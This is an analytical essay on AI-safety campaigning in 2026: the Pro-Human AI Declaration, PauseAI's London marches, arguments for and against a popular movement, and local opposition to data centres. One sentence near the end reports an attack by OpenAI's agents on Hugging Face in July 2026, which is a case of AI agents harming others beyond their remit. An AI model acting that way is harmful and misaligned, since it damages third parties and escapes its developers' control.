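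Most of the other principles would not affect the race, and one could make it worse. The declaration opposes AI monopolies that concentrate power and stifle innovation. If a government broke up the leading developer to increase competition, more companies would have a reason to cut corners on safety. Someone who fears concentrated power more than haste may still consider that trade-off worthwhile, but the declaration does not acknowledge it.

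Two further principles show how easily a legislature could satisfy only one half of the coalition. The first, on personal liability, calls for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited products aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm. Lawmakers could enact the part about children and drop the rest. The second would require developers to test chatbots before release, as drug companies test medicines, but it specifies tests for suicidal thoughts, worsening mental illness and "other known harms". A test for a harm that has never occurred, such as a model permanently escaping its developer, would need separate legislation.

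### What happened to the demand on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute had published a Superintelligence Statement whose only demand was a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it could be safe and controllable. Comparing that statement with the Pro-Human AI Declaration is an unusually direct test of the dilution objection, because the same organisation sought support for both within five months.

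The broader declaration kept the October statement's demand, with the same two conditions, and added three demands about control: the off-switch, the rule on designs and the independent review. So the unions and churches signed a longer list of measures against loss of control than the scientists and celebrities had in October.

The declaration's wording around the demand is weaker than the October statement's. The statement gave possible human extinction as one of its reasons, but the declaration never mentions extinction. Its preamble warns of threats to jobs, privacy, democracy, family and faith, and of an "influential fringe" that wants to alter or replace humanity. The signatories also agree only "with the spirit of" the principles, so they can reject any particular one.

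The publicity gave even less attention to the coalition's demand for a ban on superintelligence, which neither the institute's press release nor Dawn's report mentions. The press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), highlights three principles: no legal personhood for AI, labels on AI-generated content, and criminal liability for executives. Dawn's report names the same three. It quotes Tegmark on superintelligence, but only on its power to replace every human job.

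Ekō, a campaigning organisation with 23 million members, then took the declaration to the public. Its main appeal, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), says once that AI should not "wipe us out", but gives far more space to billionaires, surveillance, children and rising energy and healthcare bills. Another version, *Support Pro-Human AI* (2026), aims for a million signatures and asks people to support only the declaration's five headings. It links to the full text, but people can sign without seeing any demand about superintelligence. If Ekō reaches its target, lawmakers will know that a million people support the principle that humans should be in charge, but no lawmaker would dispute that principle.

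The Future of Life Institute did report support for the ban separately in *New Poll* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters that it had commissioned that February. In the survey, 69 per cent agreed with the ban and 9 per cent disagreed. Support was lower than for any other single principle with a published figure. 83 per cent wanted off-switches, and 77 per cent wanted to stop companies exploiting children's emotional attachment to AI. The margin of error was 4.7 points, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the 14-point gap between the ban and off-switches is too large for that.

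Those figures probably overstate support for every principle, because the survey asked people whether they agreed with statements that are easy to agree with, much as YouGov did with the extinction statement in 2023. They are more useful for ranking the principles, and a politician who wanted to adopt the most popular ones first would have reason to leave the ban until last.

### Who was new

The most famous signatories added little new support for the demand. Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck, the former national security adviser Susan Rice, the businessman Richard Branson and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had already signed the October statement.

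The organisations matter more. The American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and the Progressive Democrats of America all endorsed the declaration, which calls for a ban on superintelligence. Organisations like these have members to mobilise and established contacts with politicians. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) claims the support of 908 people and 313 organisations on its website, but the number of organisations is a poor measure of political weight, because the list names several twice and includes a travel website and a permaculture group.

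The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the main American union federation, attached its own statement. The statement supports the "spirit" of the principles and repeats the five headings, then sets out eight policies, including stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a voice for workers in AI research. It never mentions superintelligence. It also urges people to recognise AI's limitations and reject the idea that its adoption is inevitable, which is hard to reconcile with a warning that AI may soon surpass everyone. The unions are interested in the declaration, but this statement is weak evidence that they would push hard for the ban.

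ControlAI, PauseAI and other groups devoted to severe risk also signed, as did Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They evidently did not think the other 32 principles made the one on superintelligence worthless. But they gave up little by signing, since they could continue their own campaigns.

### Agreeing on a measure, or only on a word

Whether such a coalition can get a law passed depends on what its members have agreed on. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "incompletely theorized agreement" for cases in which people agree on a decision but not on the reasons for it. For example, judges on one court may all rule for the same party while disagreeing about the purpose of the law they are applying.

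In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) proposed that researchers worried about near-term AI risks should cooperate in this way with those worried about long-term ones. They thought it suited cases where a practical problem is urgent and the deeper disagreement is unlikely to end soon, such as military AI. One person may want to restrict autonomous weapons because they could kill the wrong people next year, another because they could hand control of armies to machines, and both can support the same treaty.

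Stix and Maas compared three scientific communities to show what unity can achieve. Nanotechnology researchers split publicly in the early 2000s, above all in a 2003 debate between Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley. The quarrel reduced an uncertain subject to two opposed positions, and the field lost a chance to involve politicians in developing the technology responsibly. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar over worries about new infectious organisms and set shared standards for work on recombinant DNA. In the 1950s and 1960s, technical and social scientists worked together against anti-ballistic missile systems. They agreed on concrete goals, built relationships with officials and Soviet colleagues, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972.

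These cases are better evidence for cooperation in general than for agreements without shared reasons. The biologists broadly shared a fear of biological hazards, and the opponents of missile defence had a common theory of how it would upset nuclear deterrence. Neither group had to unite people who feared unemployment with people who feared extinction. Both were also communities of experts whose influence came partly from looking impartial, and a coalition that includes Bannon and the teachers' union will not look impartial.

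The Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which Stix and Maas also mention, is a closer precedent. Governments with opposed ideologies accepted it in 1948 without agreeing on where rights come from. Like the Pro-Human AI Declaration, it was a list of broad principles, so such a text can eventually matter a great deal. But the two main treaties that turned it into binding law did not open for signature until 1966, and that is too slow for people who expect superintelligence within a few years.

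Stix and Maas acknowledged weaknesses in their proposal. An incompletely theorized agreement can be brittle, because parties that have never explored their differences don't know which new question will divide them. It is also a stopgap, and a community that settles early on one policy may cut short the discussion that would have led to a better one. They were most critical of agreements that never get beyond vague principles, such as a promise that developers will "ensure responsible AI development", because people then stop discussing their differences and still get no policy. They advised tying any such agreement to concrete measures.

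By that standard, the declaration is uneven. A legislator could turn the demands for labels and off-switches into a bill fairly quickly, but would find almost nothing to draft from in the principle that AI must be "free from perverse private or authoritarian interests."

An agreement that stays vague can turn into a conflationary alliance, a term the AI researcher Andrew Critch introduced in a 2023 essay about the word "consciousness". The people he asked all agreed that consciousness was valuable but meant many different things by it. Such an alliance lasts as long as nobody defines the shared word too closely, so its members have a reason to keep it vague. They may want different things done without realising it, whereas the parties to an incompletely theorized agreement know what they want done and differ about why.

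"Replace" may be such a word. The preamble uses it for chatbots that take over from friends and counsellors, machines that take people's jobs, and a future in which something else succeeds humanity. That helps people with different fears recognise one another, but a law that prevents one kind of replacement won't necessarily prevent the others.

"Human control" is another, because the declaration never says which humans. Suppose Congress is considering a bill that would ban training any model more capable than today's best until an international panel of scientists agrees that people could control it. The bill would also let foreign inspectors into American data centres to check. Four hypothetical signatories each interpret "human control" differently.

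| Who should be in control | Likely view of the bill |
|---|---|
| Workers, who should decide whether their employer brings in AI | Mild support, because existing models could still replace them |
| Parents, who should decide what a chatbot may say to their child | Mild support, because existing chatbots would stay on sale |
| The nation, which should answer to no foreign power over AI | Opposition, because foreigners would get a veto and a right of inspection |
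| Humanity as a whole, over any superintelligence | Strong support |

The bill's sponsors could add a rule requiring workers' consent, but that might lose signatories who dislike giving unions power over businesses. They could remove the foreign inspectors to win back the nationalist, but then American developers might stop while foreign ones continued undetected. All four signatories could probably vote for a bill that only required an off-switch. If real signatories are divided in this way, the coalition would support a modest measure but split over the one most likely to slow the race.

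The declaration's website lists Mustafa Suleyman, without an affiliation, among its four most prominent signatories. Suleyman heads Microsoft AI, and *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for 'superintelligence'* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that he wanted the company's superintelligence to serve humanity. Microsoft believes it can build a superintelligence that humans can control, according to the L.A. Times' *If we say AIs deserve rights, it could start to believe it* (2026). Suleyman can therefore endorse human control wholeheartedly and still develop the technology that the declaration would prohibit.

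Suleyman may be sincere. As in the two-developer game, a developer can want a ban that applies to everyone and keep building until there is one. But unless he supports an actual bill, outsiders can't tell whether he wants the ban or only agrees with the heading it appears under.

### What followed

The Future of Life Institute accompanied the declaration with an advertising campaign called "Protect What's Human". The institute planned to spend up to $8 million on the campaign, which began in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The advertisements could make AI a more prominent issue before the midterm elections, but the institute, as a charity, cannot endorse candidates or ballot measures. Joe Allen of the advocacy group Humans First, who attended the New Orleans meeting, doubted that money could do much, telling Nguyen that people can inspire a pro-human movement but not engineer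 one.

A more permanent body has since grown out of the same network. The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations on four continents, including Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Atlantic Council, AI Safety Asia and Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative. Aguirre is one of its founders, together with the businessman Frank McCourt, whose Project Liberty works on giving people control of their data. It has five workstreams:

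- coordinating state, federal and international policy
- designing AI systems that are safe, open and fair
- helping countries other than the United States and China to work together
- developing messages that move people from concern to action
- creating market demand for better AI

The coalition is more professional than the gathering in New Orleans, and its leadership looks less like a popular alliance. Its steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the philanthropic Omidyar Network, the research institute Mila and Ergo Impact, with no union or church among them. The coalition's chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, signed the declaration as president of the Project Liberty Institute, which endorsed the text but said its provisions on liability and competition needed more work. That reservation is sensible, but liability is one of the few subjects on which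 parents' groups and people worried about catastrophe want nearly the same law.

The declaration's critics have mostly targeted its sponsor. Dawn reports that prominent figures in Silicon Valley and the White House regard the institute's efforts as "doomerism" that would slow innovation and let China get ahead. The declaration never mentions extinction, so the charge of doomerism fits it poorly. The point about China is stronger, because the declaration does not say how a ban would bind other countries. Critics expect an American ban to hold back the United States while China keeps advancing.

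The extinction-focused groups that signed have not publicly attacked the declaration, though some safety campaigners voiced a more general worry about such alliances before PauseAI's London march that February. One alternative is Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI*, a pledge promoted by online video creators with more than 300 million subscribers. It also starts from scams, deepfakes, imitations of artists and children's exposure to algorithms, but everyone who signs makes the same single demand, for a global slowdown through international agreements. The Center for AI Safety is to deliver the signatures to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels. The pledge addresses the objection about China better than the declaration does, and lawmakers can't satisfy it with a labelling rule. However, it does not commit any union or church to act, and signing takes even less commitment from a viewer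 than from an organisation.

The declaration's signatories do not appear to have campaigned together for any particular bill, and the Pro-Human AI Coalition's website names none. Some have shown that they can, since SAG-AFTRA, Encode and the California affiliate of the Economic Security Project all backed SB 1047. The conservative signatories have no such record with these groups, apart from opposing the moratorium. Senator Bernie Sanders has since introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, so each signatory can now be asked to support the declaration's most severe demand as legislation. The bill would also create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, which conservative signatories could give as a reason to refuse.

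## The London march and the case against a popular movement

On Saturday 28 February 2026, four days before the Pro-Human AI Declaration came out, two British groups with different fears about AI marched through London together. This was harder than signing the declaration, which an organisation could do without ever meeting the other signatories again. PauseAI UK campaigns on the dangers of future AI and wants a global pause in frontier research until developers know how to build powerful systems safely. Pull the Plug campaigns mainly on the harms of today's AI products. Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, who used to work in film, set up Pull the Plug at the end of 2025, according to Transformer.

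The marchers met outside OpenAI's office and walked around King's Cross to the offices of Meta, Google DeepMind and Google, stopping at each for speeches. About 300 people were there at the peak. Pull the Plug put the day's total at 500, including an assembly afterwards. Evans (2026), in *My lesson in misery from an anti-AI march*, a mocking column for the Spectator, counted 100 at the opening rally. In Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), a volunteer claims "thousands" attended, far more than any other estimate. Even 300 was many more than the few dozen who came to PauseAI's London protest the previous summer.

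In its press release, PauseAI (2026) named three groups in the coalition. They wanted different things.

| Group | Main concern | Demand |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI UK | Extinction and loss of control | The head of every AI company should publicly support a pause, on condition that all the others pause too and independent auditors check |
| Pull the Plug | Harm from current AI products | The government should hold binding citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions |
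| Assemble | Weak democratic representation | Wider use of citizens' assemblies |

The coalition's joint statement, which appears in MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), presents the assemblies and the pause together.

Joseph Miller, who runs PauseAI UK, kept its campaign separate from Pull the Plug's. PauseAI had its own branding, sign-up page and demand. People who signed up there read about extinction and the race between companies, and learned that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would support a conditional pause. Miller wanted Pull the Plug's supporters in the crowd but did not want PauseAI's message to include their concerns.

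PauseAI's demand is modest. In the two-developer game, a promise to be cautious if the other developer is cautious doesn't change what either gains by racing. The promise could help if two cautious developers would stay cautious, because each would learn that the other was willing. Otherwise the auditors matter more than the promise, because without them a developer could promise caution and race anyway.

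### What the marchers heard

The separation was harder to maintain at the march than online. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, but Rachael Kent, an academic who had won a class action against Apple over its App Store prices, spoke about corporate power and hardly mentioned AI. Outside Meta's office, a host asked the crowd whether it trusted technology companies with its jobs, data and children, and got a loud "no" each time. Transformer's reporter met illustrators who feared AI would copy and replace their work, and many people worried about data centres.

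*Thoughts on the Pause AI protest* (2026) is by a first-time protester who expects superintelligence to kill everyone but is otherwise optimistic about AI. The writer estimated that about half the placards were PauseAI's and a third Pull the Plug's. The writer liked walking with people who opposed human extinction, but thought most of the speeches were foolish, including a complaint that nuclear reactors would power new data centres. To the writer, the march felt like a generic left-wing protest against big technology companies. The writer might go to another PauseAI protest, but probably not one held jointly with a group the writer disliked.

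A coalition can therefore lose committed people as well as gain new ones. It's unclear how many people PauseAI lost. Another marcher replied that the day had exceeded expectations, and a full-time PauseAI volunteer thought the dilution did little harm because the march was aimed at journalists and the general public.

Journalists didn't all describe the march the same way, though. The day before, CNA's *UK activists plan protests over climate, social impacts of AI data centres* presented it as one of the biggest events in two days of protest that the environmental charity Global Action Plan was coordinating against data centres. Computer Weekly's *UK to see weekend protests against ‘dirty datacentres’* lists Pull the Plug among the groups taking part. PauseAI had not mentioned data centres on its own page, but it could not stop reporters from describing the march in terms of its partner's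 concerns.

Nobody knows how many marchers came for each group. In *One year of PauseAI UK*, Miller claims that the two groups turned out in equal numbers. A commenter on the protester's account guessed, based on sign-ups and what they saw, that Pull the Plug supporters outnumbered PauseAI's three to one. PauseAI would have brought 150 of the 300 marchers by Miller's account and 75 by the commenter's.

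The difference matters for Miller's claim that PauseAI's protests were doubling in size about every seven months. A reader objected that he had counted Pull the Plug's supporters in the February total. The reader estimated that the last four protests, held over two and a half years, drew roughly 20, 20, 40 and 150 people who had come to demand a pause. Miller accepted that nobody should take the seven-month figure literally, but thought 150 was too low because many people had come for both groups.

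At the assembly, people sat at about a dozen tables to discuss their worries about AI and what to do about them, and each table chose someone to summarise its discussion for the room. At the first-time protester's table, three of the six people were mainly worried about extinction, and the summary put it first in a long list. Another table agreed that people should be able to hide the AI button in WhatsApp. PauseAI's leaders later said that people who had come because of current harms had arrived at the demand for a pause by themselves. Some may have, but listing extinction first doesn't show that a table agreed to a pause.

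### The objections on LessWrong

Before the march, Miller had asked for opinions on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who fear extinction from AI. In his experience, most people in AI safety liked the idea of a broad coalition but had misgivings once he proposed working with an actual group that didn't emphasise existential risk. He had found Pull the Plug's organisers sincere and good to work with.

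One person replied that they and many others worried about conflationary alliances. Another argued more fully against talking about unrelated harms. The policies that would substantially reduce the risk are radical, such as forbidding private individuals to own more than eight of the chips used to train AI, or negotiating an international pause with China. Politicians and voters will accept such policies only if they understand fairly accurately what companies are trying to build, which is a system that is more capable than any human and that nobody knows how to control. This is hard to convey because listeners tend to imagine a better chatbot, so time spent on unrelated harms is lost.

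The same commenter would have felt differently if campaigners already had a feasible policy that would help substantially and needed only more supporters. So the disagreement depends on whether people can usefully support a policy without understanding the danger it addresses. The actors who campaigned for SB 1047 while dismissing catastrophic risk show that this is sometimes possible, though that bill was much milder than a pause. An illustrator who wants AI companies to slow down could also support a pause for her own reasons. But a copyright law might satisfy her, and she would then have little reason to keep supporting a pause that made services more expensive or delayed medicines.

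Campaigners can be accurate about the risk and still win allies. In New Orleans, union officials and pastors heard the case about superintelligence before they agreed to the declaration's principles. That case is harder to explain at a march, where a speaker has a few minutes and the next one may talk about something else.

### Whether a citizens' assembly should decide

Pull the Plug's own demand, for a citizens' assembly whose decisions would bind the government, caused a separate argument. In a citizens' assembly, organisers select ordinary people by lot so that the group resembles the population. The members hear evidence from experts, discuss it and decide what to recommend.

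One commenter on LessWrong thought an assembly would probably be a disaster, because large parts of the public had been badly misinformed about vaccines, genetically modified food and nuclear power. Another replied that assembly members are paid to study the subject in depth, so their conclusions should be better informed than a typical voter's first opinion. This is a good answer to the worry about ignorance, but someone who fears extinction still wouldn't know whether an assembly would choose a pause.

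There is some reason to expect public sympathy for a popular movement. Real Media's *Pull The Plug* describes a representative British survey in which about nine in ten people wanted AI development to put fairness, safety and social benefit ahead of economic gain, speed and international competition, though that is easy to agree with. In the Opinium poll of September 2026, which asked about the most powerful systems, 55 per cent wanted a pause or a complete stop. If organisers drew 100 people at random from a public divided this way, those who wanted a pause or stop would fail to form a majority about one time in five, before anyone had heard any evidence or changed their mind.

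That uncertainty suits Pull the Plug, which wants the public to have a say whatever the public decides, but PauseAI wants a particular result. The two groups could campaign together for an assembly and then disagree over its conclusions. A British assembly also could not bind American or Chinese developers, so even a favourable decision would be only a step towards the treaty that PauseAI wants.

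Some people who fear extinction support the idea. *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, a petition on the UK Parliament website, cites both Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of extinction within 30 years and the possible loss of millions of jobs. The larger obstacle may be political. According to Transformer, climate and economic campaigners have often asked for citizens' assemblies, but rarely with much success.

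### Demands that go out of date

Leicht had argued in September 2025 against building a movement at all, shortly before Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about superintelligence for general readers. He meant an organised body of voters whom campaigners had taught to care about AI safety and could mobilise to pressure politicians. He expected such a movement to do more harm than good. His case rests on several largely independent premises, so some can be right and others wrong.

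Leicht first argues that nobody knows much about which AI policies will work. The best policy depends on how competitive Chinese models are and on how much of a model's ability comes from training rather than from the computing power it uses when answering, and both keep changing. He thinks that if a movement had formed around a pause at the level of GPT-4, or around limits for models trained with 10^25 operations, its demand would already be unworkable.

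Leicht thinks a movement, unlike a small group of experts, can't drop such a demand and choose another, because its members joined for the old demand and will see a change as betrayal. His example is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy. After the referendum, nobody could redirect those supporters to another cause. He adds that the modest measures safety groups were then seeking, such as transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers, are too dull to rally a crowd.

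PauseAI's published proposal names technical thresholds, including the same 10^25 operations, but its slogan and its demand at the London march leave them out. PauseAI also wants an international agency to decide when developers may safely build more powerful systems. It could therefore revise the thresholds without changing what its supporters march for. The San Francisco protest of March 2026 asked company heads for almost the same conditional commitment as the London march. In *Stop AI march*, Sloan admired this as a rare protest demand with a real objective that companies could conceivably meet. So far this premise looks weak when applied to a movement for a pause.

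The case against a popular movement is stronger when applied to the laws that politicians are likely to pass first. PauseAI UK has also campaigned for developers to be liable for harm, and for an amendment to a cybersecurity bill to ensure the government's AI Security Institute is told about new kinds of AI-enabled attack. One MP, Iqbal Mohamed, tabled an amendment for the group. But Miller estimated that about 20 volunteers did more than three hours of such work a month, and that perhaps 100 would fairly reliably turn up when asked. The people who can switch from a global pause to a clause in a cybersecurity bill are a small, well-informed team, much like the expert groups Leicht prefers, and nobody has yet shown that a large crowd would make that switch with them.

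Leicht also argues that a movement for AI safety can't tell whether it is succeeding. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but a fall in the risk of extinction isn't observable. An apparent victory may be harmful, for instance if companies stop releasing their most advanced models but keep using them internally, where outsiders know less about them.

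PauseAI measures its progress by results it can count. Its sign-up page for the march treated Hassabis's support for a pause as one success, with the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic still to be won over. In August 2025, more than 60 British politicians signed its open letter criticising Google DeepMind, which had not given the AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A few months later, the company provided early access to its next major model, Gemini 3 Pro, though the letter may not have been the reason. Such results can keep volunteers motivated, and early access for outside testers probably helps. Leicht is right that they don't show whether the overall danger has fallen. But the results of expert lobbying don't show this either, and he does not tell experts to stop.

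### Whether other causes take over

Leicht expects more popular causes to capture a safety movement because it would lack stable demands and visible results. Opposition to big companies, fear for jobs and concern for the environment are easier to explain and to campaign on. He also expects politicians to notice the mismatch between these causes and AI safety. If a crowd wants "AI regulation" in general, a minister can satisfy it with any AI law, including one that does nothing about severe risk.

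Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would bring in too many passionate people who understand the situation badly. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, the research group behind the British message trial, replied that many technical and policy specialists underestimate what the public can understand. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US suggested limiting the danger by welcoming people whatever their reasons, as long as they support the group's proposed solution.

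Alex McCoy, who builds support on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, gave the most direct reply to Leicht in Transformer. He argued that Congress will legislate on AI whatever the safety community does, and that the organised constituencies that take part will shape the result. He also thinks the people most affected fight hardest. The bargaining over state AI laws supports him, since legislators repeatedly offered to spare the child-safety laws that parents' groups were defending. But it also supports Leicht, because those offers did not protect laws on frontier developers.

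John Sherman, who runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to general audiences, would start with the worries people already have about AI and lead people from them to concern about extinction. He calls these worries side roads. Transformer's article gives the example of a family in Ohio. The father is uneasy about the AI policy at his office, a company is building a data centre behind the local school, and a teenager is using ChatGPT in ways nobody knows about. Sherman says that safety advocates who refuse to start with such worries have not been making progress.

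PauseAI UK's march from near the BBC to Downing Street on 21 November 2026 was a better test of capture than its joint march with Pull the Plug nine months earlier. Anews' *London protest calls for stricter AI regulation amid growing safety concerns* (2026) put the turnout in the hundreds, and ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026) at roughly 1,000. PauseAI was still focused on extinction risk. Marchers carried placards calling AI an extinction threat and telling companies not to build AGI. All three marchers quoted in Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* gave extinction as a reason for coming, and one distinguished it from cybersecurity.

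Two weeks later, on 5 December, Pull the Plug held its own march, again called the March Against the Machines. It demanded tighter regulation and a halt to new data centres. One marcher, a bookkeeper, spoke about jobs, farmland, water and wealth concentrated at the top. It isn't clear why the groups marched separately this time.

If PauseAI's protests had been doubling every seven months from 300 people, about 710 would have come in November, or about 360 if the starting point was its own 150 supporters. The actual turnout of nearly 1,000 exceeded both projections, so the group evidently did not need a partner to hold a larger march. The February coalition may still have been necessary, because some of the new marchers may have first heard of PauseAI through it.

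Events probably helped more. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, a Social Change Lab article in Waging Nonviolence, lists five things that successful movements need: shared grievances, a triggering event, leaders with a compelling story, resources and political opportunity. In 2025 AI had not yet had a triggering event. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, and the Anthropic researchers' warnings that September, would have helped a group focused on loss of control more than one focused on current products.

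Leicht was right, though, that the more popular causes would keep growing. Common Dreams' *Down With Data Centers* calls for protests in at least 30 countries on 23 and 24 January 2027, in defence of jobs, rights, children's futures and freedom from surveillance. Campaigners for these causes have not taken over PauseAI, but they may outnumber its supporters, and a politician who wants to respond to anger about AI will hear a great deal from them.

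### Whether organised support looks fake

Leicht credits the 99–1 Senate vote against the moratorium on state AI laws to politicians' belief that public opposition was genuine. He thinks the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed that opposition if safety groups had spent the previous year building a movement on the populist right. A senator doesn't care much about 5,000 activists as voters, but may treat them as a sign that many more people feel the same way. If funders recruited the activists, they no longer indicate wider support, and Leicht thinks officials would then start to doubt spontaneous support too.

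PauseAI reports that its volunteers were among those who contacted senators before the vote. Leicht answers that their contribution was tiny compared with Steve Bannon's, and that this is the only reason nobody used it to discredit the opposition. If he is right, the moratorium fight did not test the premise.

Opponents do make the accusation he feared. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to communicate AI risks as propaganda paid for with "unaccountable dark money". PauseAI is an odd target, since the British group costs about £100,000 a year to run, while Leading the Future, a political fund backed by venture capitalists and AI executives, has reported raising more than $75 million. *Reflections on the largest AI safety protest in US history*, the organisers' account of the San Francisco protest, found that virtually everyone who came knew someone else who was going.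 That doesn't make the crowd fake, but it does make the turnout weak evidence of what people outside those social circles think.

Politicians can also find that out from polls, which anyone can check without trusting a campaign group. Polls in 2026 showed large majorities for more regulation. Safety groups were campaigning more openly by late 2025, when a second attempt at preemption also failed. This record suggests that organised campaigning has not made public support worthless. Officials may have private doubts that don't show up in their votes, so Leicht may still be right about some of them.

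### The radical flank

His last objection is that moderate experts will share the blame for a movement's excesses. Few people know the field well enough to tell a policy institute from a protest group, especially when they share funders and conferences. He recalls how much AI safety suffered from a scandal that was not mainly about AI, the fall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and prominent donor to effective altruism who was convicted of fraud.

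Social scientists use the term "radical flank effect" for the influence a movement's most confrontational members have on its moderates. Radicals may draw attention to an issue and make moderates seem reasonable partners, or they may disgust people so much that the whole cause suffers. Rogers thinks violence is especially likely to have the second effect.

Her example of the first is Insulate Britain, which blocked major roads to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked its tactics, and the group said it had failed. But based on its research, Social Change Lab credits the group with greatly raising the profile of home insulation, after which more moderate groups made progress and policy changed. One case can't establish a general rule, and energy bills were rising steeply around the same time, which would have increased interest in insulation anyway.

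Leicht accepts that much research finds benefits for moderates, provided the public can clearly distinguish them from the radicals, but he doubts that the public could do so in AI safety. The Center for AI Safety evidently shared this concern. It parted ways with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him, when clips emerged of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the language.

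On 10 April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. He had written online about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. PauseAI condemned the attack "and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Many social media users with no connection to AI safety celebrated the attack.

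People who share Leicht's view can point out that a public campaign's message about the end of the world reached an angry young man, and that reporters then connected him to PauseAI. Transformer's article draws almost the opposite conclusion, that the lack of a broad coalition left people's anger to lobbyists, populists and radicalised individuals. It adds that decades of warnings about climate change have not produced the violence against oil executives that one might expect if such warnings easily radicalised people.

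The attack is poor evidence for either side. The suspect had found an organisation that offered peaceful things to do, and this did not stop him, which counts against the idea that organising gives anger a safe outlet. But 34 messages in two years is a very weak tie, and a local group with regular meetings might have noticed him or changed his mind. It is also impossible to tell from one attack how many others such groups have prevented. The blame did not keep people away from PauseAI's next London march or turn the British public against regulation. Leicht most feared harm to experts' standing with officials, which would be harder to see from outside.

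### Narrow groups instead

Leicht still wants safety advocates to pay attention to the public. He recommends separate organisations, each of which credibly represents one constituency and campaigns on its own issue, such as workers on automation or artists on copyright. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that works on laws against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. A group like this is harder to capture because its members already agree on what they want. If it embarrasses itself, people are also less likely to blame AI safety experts. The groups can still help one another from one political fight to the next.

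Encode sponsored SB 1047 and was prominent in the fight against the moratorium, which is good evidence that such a group can matter for severe risk as well. But Encode already cared about frontier AI. An artists' association that wants only payment for copied work has no reason to ask for safety tests, and may settle once it is paid. Someone has to persuade narrow groups to support rules on frontier developers, and that persuasion looks much like the coalition-building that Leicht warns against.

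Miller's arrangement in London was closer to Leicht's advice than their general positions suggest. PauseAI and Pull the Plug kept separate members, messages and demands, cooperated for a day, and by the end of the year were each marching on their own issue. PauseAI differs from Leicht's model mainly in being openly about extinction, so it can't protect safety experts from being associated with protesters. But its name states its central demand, which makes that demand hard to lose to a partner without changing the name.

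## Local opposition to data centres

Protests against AI data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run their models, have spread more widely than any other public mobilisation connected with AI. Americans held 142 of them in 42 states over one weekend in July 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). PauseAI's largest march, by comparison, drew about 1,000 people at most.

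Data Center Watch, a research firm that sells reports on the political risks of data centre projects, has tracked opposition to them since before it became national news. Its first count, *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, found 142 groups in 24 states. By the end of March 2026, the firm had found 833 groups in 49 states (Data Center Watch, 2026). The table also draws on the firm's *Q2 2025 Update* (2025) and on accounts of its work in The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects* (2026), Fortune (2026) and Tom's Hardware.

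| Period | Value of projects that opponents blocked or delayed | Projects | Active groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years covered by the first report | $64 billion | – | 142 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $98 billion | – | – |
| All of 2025 | $156 billion | – | 396 at the end of the year |
| First quarter of 2026 | $130 billion | at least 75 | 833 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 45 | 843 |

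These totals probably overstate what developers have lost. Opponents blocked only $18 billion of the first $64 billion outright and delayed the rest. Developers also announce far more than they build, so some of the projects might never have gone ahead. But the totals leave out one growing kind of opposition, which may be one reason they fell in the second quarter. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) describes towns and counties that restrict data centres before anyone proposes one. Independence County in Arkansas, for example, has a moratorium until 2031, though it had no specific proposal to stop.

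Polls show that most of the public agrees with the protesters. In a May 2026 Gallup survey cited by Platformer (2026), 71 per cent of Americans opposed having a data centre built in their area, compared with 53 per cent for a nuclear power plant. The news site Heatmap put opposition at 75 per cent that August, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). The level of opposition depends on the question. In October, an Ohio Northern University poll found that 55 per cent of Ohioans opposed construction in their communities, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that 71 per cent favoured a temporary ban in a Bowling Green State University poll that month.

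On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose new limits in 40 of them. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, which has fewer than a thousand residents. National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) cautions developers that local approval is getting harder to get, but adds that many of the measures are mild. Several apply only to centres that use more than 25 megawatts or last only 180 days, and state law often protects projects already approved.

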